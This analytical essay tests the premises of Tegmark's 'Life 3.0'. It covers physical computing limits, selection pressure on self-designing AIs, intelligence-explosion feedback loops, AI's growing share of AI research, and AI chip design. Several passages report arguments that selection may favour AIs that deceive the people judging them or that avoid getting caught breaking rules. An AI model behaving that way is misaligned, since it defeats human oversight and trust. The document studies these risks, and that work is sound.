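The first row uses the switching energy from *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the second comes from *Information thermodynamics*, and the third comes from *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020). The rows are not equivalent, because one nerve impulse can reach thousands of synapses, but every event in the brain uses millions of times the minimum energy.

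The table also makes chips look better than they are. Carlsmith cites an estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors. If each switched once, the multiplication would use about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly what a synapse uses per bit. A V100 uses about a hundred times that much per operation, because it also has to move data around and run everything else on the chip. Electronics has escaped biology's energy limits because a data centre can draw more power than a body can supply to a brain, not because chips use energy more efficiently.

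Erasures and operations are different units. An 8-bit operation that keeps no record of its inputs erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the brain's maximum to about 9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. The best digital multipliers now known erase about 512 bits per operation, which would lower the maximum to about 10¹⁹. But the limit applies only to erasure. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, so computing itself has no minimum energy. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one, without knowing whether the old one was made of brick.

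The comparison also leaves out memory and the speed at which a machine can move data, either of which may limit a computer more than arithmetic does. Most importantly, it leaves out software. A machine with ample computing power is useless without the right program, and finding that program can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

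Lloyd asked what the laws of physics would allow a computer to do if engineering were no obstacle. He imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, so the laptop could perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the laptop could use all the energy in its mass, E would be mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits.

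It would also be a billion-degree plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's power output. Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each held one bit and changed 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even that would require nearly perfect reversible computing, because if every operation erased a single bit at body temperature, the machine would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

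Lloyd's numbers are upper limits, and he says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach them. Premise 2 is still the safest of the four, because it doesn't require reaching them. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so engineers could fall short of it by a factor of a trillion trillion and still exceed Carlsmith's estimate.

### Premise 4: a self-designing system can leave the limits behind

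Tegmark writes that Life 3.0 would be "finally fully free from its evolutionary shackles". This could mean that it would no longer have an evolved body, with a brain that runs on 20 watts and has to fit in a skull. That follows easily if the first three premises are true, because a system that can design and build its own hardware need not copy ours. It would have new limits, such as its electricity supply and the time needed to build a factory.

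The phrase could also mean that natural selection would stop acting on it, which is much more doubtful. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark argues that human brains have learned to defy their genes, for example by using contraception, and that feelings are now the ultimate authority. The economist Robin Hanson replies in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that evolution will continue and may eventually remove those who are more inclined to rebel. He was writing about humans, but the same reasoning applies to machines that design their successors.

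Suppose two lineages of machines each start with one member. In the first, every machine builds two successors before it wears out. In the second, every machine builds one and spends the rest of its time on mathematics. After 20 generations, the first lineage has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, members and the second still has one. This difference arises even though there are no random mutations and every machine is exactly what its designer intended. If metal or electricity then runs short, the second lineage may die out, because its only member has to compete with more than a million machines for what is left.

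Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI systems. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. AI systems differ because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. They resemble earlier systems because developers copy, modify and imitate what worked, which Hendrycks says is enough even without anything like reproduction. Some spread more than others because people prefer them.

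His example is web browsers, which were deliberately designed but still subject to selection. Intelligent people designed every version of Internet Explorer, but it died out as users left for Chrome. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, is based on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that do whatever helps them spread, whether or not they intend to. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and may therefore outcompete it. This part of his argument is less convincing than the first, because Lewontin's conditions show that selection can happen, but not how strong it will be or what it will favour. Selection can also favour traits that are useful to people, as it has in the thousands of years that farmers have bred cattle for docility.

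This objection depends on a distinction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make in *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems are good enough and control how they reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment and nobody is in charge of it. Simulations provide some evidence of what ecosystem scenarios can produce. Researchers have released small self-copying programs into simulated worlds called Tierra and Avida, where computing resources were scarce, and *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that parasites and cooperation evolved there spontaneously. Szathmáry and his colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, they say this control must be absolute and complete. *Domesticated, not feral*, a reply by Boudry that *Adapting the Process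 of Adaptation* (2026) cites, describes evolvable AI in its subtitle as "not yet a Darwinian threat".

Selection might still matter less once designers can change their successors as much as they like. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, tests this with a model. Each program m designs a successor n with probability Qₙₘ, and people give it an amount of computing power fₘ, which is its fitness. If yₘ is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of program n in the next is the sum, over all programs m, of:

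Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ

In biology, offspring are usually much like their parents. If they were identical, average fitness would rise in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half the population had a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3, the average would be 2 and the variance 1, so the next generation's average would be 2.5. But a self-designing AI may produce something quite unlike itself, and this difference can outweigh the effect of selection. Harris gives the example of a chain of programs, each designing one successor that is less fit than itself. Fitness then falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent it because there are no other programs to select.

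In this model, a program's success depends on how well its descendants do over the long run. A program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 will lose to a program with a fitness of 1 whose descendants all have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has multiplied by 3 and the second by 512.

Harris then adds two assumptions, that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay identical to it. Under these assumptions, fitness concentrates at the highest value that any reachable program has. The second assumption is quite realistic, because software is easy to copy. Self-design alone therefore does not guarantee that selection will determine which programs prevail, but self-design combined with easy copying probably does. The result also depends on what people reward.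 If a program gains computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who judge it, the model predicts that both traits will evolve. The model is only a first step, because it leaves out communication between AIs and its programs cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do.

The best reply on Tegmark's behalf is that a designer could keep its goals from changing. A machine could check a digital copy of its goals bit by bit and scrap any successor in which they had changed, which no animal can do. Selection needs variation, so if every machine had the same goals and kept them, selection could still favour better chips or faster factories, but it could not favour some goals over others.

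This faces two difficulties. First, an exact copy of the goals works only if the successor interprets them in the same way, and a successor with a very different design may not. Tegmark himself, in a passage Hanson quotes, says that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it is possible. Second, fixing the goals of one lineage does not fix the goals of others. If several lineages had different goals and each copied its own perfectly, selection between them would become more effective, because the goals that made a lineage successful would pass intact to the next generation. Preventing this would take either a single lineage or an agreement that all of them kept. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection.

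Premise 4 is therefore true if it means leaving evolved bodies behind, which is all the argument needs. Life 3.0 would be free of natural selection only under special conditions, and Tegmark gives no reason to expect those conditions.

### Premise 3: AI can design and build AI and its hardware

Premises 1 and 2 could both be true without Life 3.0 appearing for a very long time. If they are true, a thinking machine much faster and larger than a brain is physically possible, but people may still not know how to build one. Carlsmith found that computers in 2020 could already perform as many operations a second as his favoured estimates required, but he warned that this did not mean AI as capable as the brain would arrive soon.

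The existence of human beings also does little to support the argument. People prove that matter can be intelligent on 20 watts, but evolution took almost four billion years to produce them, and there are no instructions to follow. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler ways to build a human-level mind than the one evolution found. Hanson objects that this is only a suspicion and that the book relies on it heavily.

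Hanson also notes that a book about life redesigning its hardware contains little on how it would do so, and mostly describes AI systems rewriting their own software. This is a real gap, because substrate independence covers only part of premise 3. Designing is information processing, so a chip design produced by a program is as real as one drawn by an engineer. But building a chip is a physical process. A simulated factory makes no chips, just as Searle's simulated storm makes no puddles, so somebody or something has to melt the sand, move the wafers and replace the pumps.

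Premise 3 is a claim about what machines can learn to do, so no argument from physics or philosophy can settle it unless one of the arguments that human-level AI is impossible succeeds. We can test it by looking at how much of the work machines already do, first in writing software, then in designing chips and robots, and finally in making them. Most of the uncertainty is in this premise, so the whole argument is about as strong as the evidence for premise 3.

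## Machines that design their own software

In 1965, I. J. Good published the classic argument that machines could take over the design of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

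Machines that design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 150, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, but none reaches 200. An explosion requires the gains to stay large enough, which depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

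Good started from a machine that beats people at everything, but one that beat them only at AI research would be enough. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark pictures the abilities of computers as a rising sea, with the critical level being the one at which machines can do AI design. Above that level, machines take over from people the work of improving machines. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Tegmark adds that such a machine could, with enough time and resources, make itself as good as any other intelligent entity at reaching any goal. If it lacked a talent for biology or plumbing, it could design a program that had one.

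Von Neumann had described a similar threshold for self-reproducing machines. He thought a machine below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, while one above it could build machines more complex than itself, and the process could become explosive. He never defined complexity precisely. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that the equivalent threshold for a language model is the ability to form and use an adequate description of its own workings, and they see no evidence that current models have this ability. This is a hypothesis, and models may be able to improve their successors without it, much as doctors treat bodies they only partly understand.

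Designing AI also involves many different jobs, and machines have taken over some more than others, so there is no exact date at which machines reach the critical level.

### Three loops

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three loops through which AI can feed back into its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the methods, data and tools that developers use to build AI. In the chip-design loop, it does the research that improves chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories.

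Forethought gives these estimates for each loop and calls the numbers very rough:

| Loop | Work AI would have to take over | Delay each time round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip design | All research on computing hardware | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About 6 |
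| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5, or 14 with all the Sun's energy |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new training method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles.

The essay's summary puts the room for growth in software at about 13 orders of magnitude, but its main text and table put it at about 12, which is the figure its calculation supports. Forethought supposes that developers will first need 10²⁹ operations to train an AI as able as the best people, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses that another 7 might be possible beyond that. The further 7 are much less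 certain than the first 5, since no known system learns that efficiently.

Forethought expects the software loop to start first. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own researchers' work and use it as training data. In the chip industry, much of the knowledge passes between specialists at companies that don't build AI, and testing an idea can require a physical experiment.

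The delays limit how sudden an explosion could be. *Life 3.0* opens with a story in which an AI redesigns its software four times in five hours. Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so the story could not happen with current methods unless the redesigns were small. Developers can test some refinements to a finished model in a day.

### When the software loop speeds up

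Whether a loop accelerates depends on its returns to research, r, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles. Total input is all the work done so far, so a hundred people put in twice as much over two years as over one.

Davidson and colleagues illustrate acceleration with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so output more than doubled whenever the population did. But the population has not doubled since 2000 and its growth has slowed, which shows that extending such curves is risky.

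Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the total research put into it. By the definition of r, A is proportional to I^r. Doubling A therefore requires multiplying I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. Compared with the doubling before it, each doubling takes:

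2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1 the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1 they get longer. The differences soon add up:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
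| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | About 15 months |

Davidson and colleagues cite a best estimate for r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient, would take 15 months at the high end of that range and 9,000 years at the low end. In putting the probability at 50 per cent, they come close to admitting that nobody knows.

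The estimates of r come mostly from the history of human research on particular kinds of software. The research organisation Epoch AI put r at about 1.4 for training programs to recognise images, 0.8 for chess programs and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to divide up limited resources. Davidson and colleagues adjust the estimates upwards because better software makes an AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and downwards because researchers need computing power for experiments. They also cite a review by Eth and Davidson that puts r between 0.5 and 2.

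The formula cannot hold forever. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years, which is impossible. Long before that, r would fall below 1 as software approached whatever limits there are, and progress would slow.

It also leaves out several things that could matter much sooner. Training delays limit how short each doubling can be. Doubling the number of AI researchers does not increase the number of chips available for their experiments. The formula also assumes that AI does all the work. If people still did a tenth of it at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however fast AI did the rest. Governments or companies could also decide to slow down, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues deliberately set aside.

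When loops run together, their r values add up, so two weak loops can accelerate where neither would alone. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip design combined, and 90 per cent for all three. The 75 per cent may look low. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one of them had an r above 1 would already be:

1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 82.5 per cent

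But the loops share some weaknesses. For example, if extra intelligence did little to help research, they would all be less effective.

### What AI does in AI research now

Most of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that this is unavoidable, because public tests can measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Because the evidence is internal, the companies choose most of what outsiders see.

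In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In a securities filing in October, the company reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code is the easiest output to count, but it is a poor measure of research because a team can write much more code without learning proportionally more.

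Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to find that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5.

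An index like this depends heavily on how the company divides up the work and who rates it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method and that AI systems help evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from under 1 per cent is more convincing than the exact level, since a flaw in the method would probably affect both months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates how often the company's agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, complete researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of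 jobs launching them and 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned this may explain part of the gain. It could also hide some of the gain, if researchers now delegate harder tasks within each time band. In its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

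In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This seems slightly inconsistent with a 35 per cent success rate on tasks of less than a day, unless the intern can do such work but often needs help. The report says that it does, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

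Tests of judgement matter more to the argument than tests of coding, because researchers have claimed their clearest advantage over AI in choosing experiments. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

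*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the same skill under more controlled conditions. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in coding ability could not affect the result. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. However, the model did not choose the tasks, and deciding which questions are worth asking may be harder.

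### Whether progress has sped up

All of this could happen without AI improving any faster if the work AI took over was never what limited progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked directly for faster improvement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment.

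METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

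The estimate is sensitive to METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of this kind of index, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is 17 per cent faster, though the two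 periods overlap, so the comparison understates any speed-up.

Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

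Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company might be moving only about twice as fast, as it would if AI made people 12 times as quick at 55 per cent of the work and no quicker at the rest.

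The doubling surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

AI has probably made AI research noticeably faster at at least one leading company. This doesn't establish that r is above 1, because handing part of the work to AI speeds up research once whatever r is, and progress could still slow down afterwards. To learn r from the companies' data, researchers would have to see whether each further gain in AI ability was enough to produce the next, which would take more than a year.

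### What people still do

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

People still come up with most of the important ideas too, though that has started to change. Infobae reports that the researchers who ran the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea in it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who refined the finished models still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their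 lead for long.

People also catch mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents present as complete can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct. But nobody can read everything the agents do. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August. Mint reports that a monitoring program there flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

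Designing its own software is one condition for full Life 3.0. AI systems now do a substantial part of this work for their lineage, while people choose the goals. METR heard at Anthropic that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Self-improvement without human involvement has a weaker record. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which models criticise and revise their own answers, rewrite their own instructions or generate their own training data. In one well-known method, a model repeatedly comments on its answer and improves it, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback on whether they are right, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Training successive models on the output of earlier ones can also degrade them, because rare kinds of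 text gradually disappear from the data.

Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code through which its model works, needs human-written benchmarks to tell which rewrites helped. Many of these experiments used older models and far less computing power than a leading company has, so they are weak evidence of how far a large effort could go.

### Reasons to expect it to fizzle

Few specialists rule out an intelligence explosion. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 23 thought that automating AI research could lead to one. But a researcher who gave an explosion only a 5 per cent chance could agree with that. Critics mostly argue that an explosion is unlikely rather than impossible.

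Hanson doubts that there is a simple general design for intelligence to find. He reads Tegmark as assuming that some undiscovered design would let a computer become much better at abstract thinking, and then learn any particular skill from little data. People don't learn that way. Students mostly acquire specific skills and are famously bad at transferring them, even from a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. Technology has also mostly advanced through many small improvements, and one team has rarely leapt far ahead of the rest.

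Thousands of agents could find thousands of small improvements in data, training methods and tools, and if r were above 1, the software loop would accelerate without a single simple discovery. Language models have also weakened Hanson's case, because one general training method has produced systems that write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions. His doubt about a small secret team has held up better, because the leading companies employ large research staffs and spend heavily on computing power, and several are nearly level.

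François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, so there is no general quantity for a machine to keep increasing. He also argued that most of what people can do depends on the language, books and tools of the civilisation around them. No single human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, and he saw no reason why a single artificial brain should. Science does improve its own tools, but by his account its progress has been roughly linear even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

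The point about civilisation is a good objection to the lone machine in Tegmark's story, but it is weaker when applied to an AI company, where agents share code, notes and results and work alongside people. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was already using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Chollet's evidence about science depends on how one counts progress. Suppose research input doubles every year and r is 1.2. Efficiency then doubles 1.2 times a year, so a graph of the number of doublings is a straight line. A field with r above 1 would therefore show exponential effort and apparently linear progress as long as people did the research. The line would bend upwards only when the improvements began to provide AI researchers.

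The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI research may face diminishing returns, because good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement in AI will produce less further progress than the one before.

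The chip example actually gives a high value for r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the four decades or so that Bloom and colleagues studied. Multiplying the researchers by 18 is a little over 4 doublings:

21 ÷ 4.2 = 5

Davidson and colleagues cite about the same figure for chips, based on different data. Ideas became much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of performance, far more than acceleration requires. Diminishing returns stop an explosion only if they push r below 1.

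This calculation doesn't address another of Thorstad's arguments, that doubling a computer's speed or memory may not double anything worth calling intelligence. Davidson and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring improvements in terms of how much they help with research, but that makes r harder to estimate, since nobody has a good record of how useful past models were to AI researchers.

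A shortage of computing power may limit AI progress more than a shortage of ideas. AI researchers learn by running experiments that train models, which takes chips. If thinking and chips are good substitutes, more AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by planning each experiment better. If they are complements, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two substitute for each other easily, which would permit an intelligence explosion on existing chips. Their second model allowed for the growing size of the leading systems, which makes a full-scale experiment more expensive every year.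 In that model the two are complements, which would probably prevent an explosion. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to show which model is right.

The 2026 evidence leans slightly towards substitution. METR did not expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and its view changed several times during the assessment. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their best agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent. TasteVal's result also supports substitution, since a model that gets more than twice as much out of each experiment needs fewer chips. But OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear, and its own supply grew a great deal while its researchers were speeding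 up.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley argues that AI cannot complete the cycle of self-improvement through software alone. This is true by definition for Life 3.0, which also designs its own hardware, but it is a weaker argument against a software explosion. Developers have repeatedly got more out of the same chips, and if Forethought's guess of 12 orders of magnitude is roughly right, much more improvement is possible. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that software would improve quickly by about 3 orders of magnitude and then slow down, after which further progress would depend on better chips and more factories.

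## Machines that design their own chips and bodies

AI systems now do much of the design work for chips. This creates a feedback loop only if AI improves chips that later AI systems run on, and most chips that AI has largely designed so far exist only as files or prototypes. Forethought considers this chip-design loop somewhat more likely to accelerate than the software loop, though each cycle would take longer.

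### From specification to tape-out

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it should run, and how much power and space it may use. The designers then choose an architecture, which sets out the chip's processing units and memories and how data will move between them. Next they write the logic in a hardware description language, which looks like ordinary program code but describes circuits that all operate at once. Engineers call this code register-transfer-level code, or RTL, because it describes how data moves between registers, which hold values from one tick of the chip's clock to the next.

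Engineers verify the logic by running test programs on a simulated chip and comparing the results with a trusted reference. Synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates, and layout software places the gates and routes the wires between them. Every signal has to get from one register to the next within one clock tick, which lasts 0.68 nanoseconds at 1.48 gigahertz. The slowest route, called the critical path, therefore limits the speed of the whole chip. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* notes that each stage takes several rounds, because designers have to trade power, speed and area against one another. Once the design passes its checks, designers send it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

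Mistakes are expensive because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge chip at well over $400 million, with verification often taking more than half of the spending. Even so, few layouts that pass simulation become working chips on the first manufacturing attempt. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports an industry survey in which only 5 per cent of respondents in 2026 had got a chip into production without a further manufacturing round, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024.

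### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known early system, worked mainly on layout. A large chip contains many memories and other ready-made blocks, and engineers can spend months deciding where to put them. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues treated this as a game. Their program placed one block at a time and received a score at the end, with higher scores for short, uncrowded wires. It improved by playing many times. In a 2021 paper in Nature, they reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers.

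Other specialists disputed this. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally outperformed it. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relied on, and had used far less computing power. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test to settle the dispute because its chip designs are secret.

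Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, though another program might have produced better ones. The dispute over whether AlphaChip beats its main rivals matters less for the question of self-design, because those rivals were also programs. Either way, software can do much of the work of placing blocks on a chip. But people had already decided what the blocks were and what counted as a good arrangement.

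### Agents that go from a brief to a layout

Design Conductor, built by the company Verkor, is a group of language-model agents that use chip-design tools to carry out nearly the whole design process. In a test that Verkor reported in March 2026, the agents received a 219-word request for a small processor. They wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the logic and tested each part. They then ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every step with a reference simulator. When the results differed, an agent searched the record of signals for the cause. In one case, the processor was carrying out instructions it should have skipped after a jump in the program.

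Once the logic worked, the agents used timing reports to make it faster. After 12 hours they had several complete layouts, the best of which ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation. Krishna and colleagues compare its benchmark score with that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011.

The 219 words already specified the instruction set, a simple five-stage design, a target speed of 1.6 gigahertz and a limit on the average number of ticks per instruction. Without that limit, the agents sometimes produced a much slower processor. They also made mistakes that a trained engineer would not. One agent reasoned that cutting the number of dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path, as though the circuit were a program that runs line by line. The tools' timing reports exposed the error, but Krishna and colleagues concluded that the system still needed experienced human architects to guide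 it.

Nobody could manufacture this processor as it stands. The layout leaves out the cache memories, and the agents made it with an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre manufacturing process but doesn't belong to any factory. Designs for similar processors are freely available online, so the models' training data may have included some.

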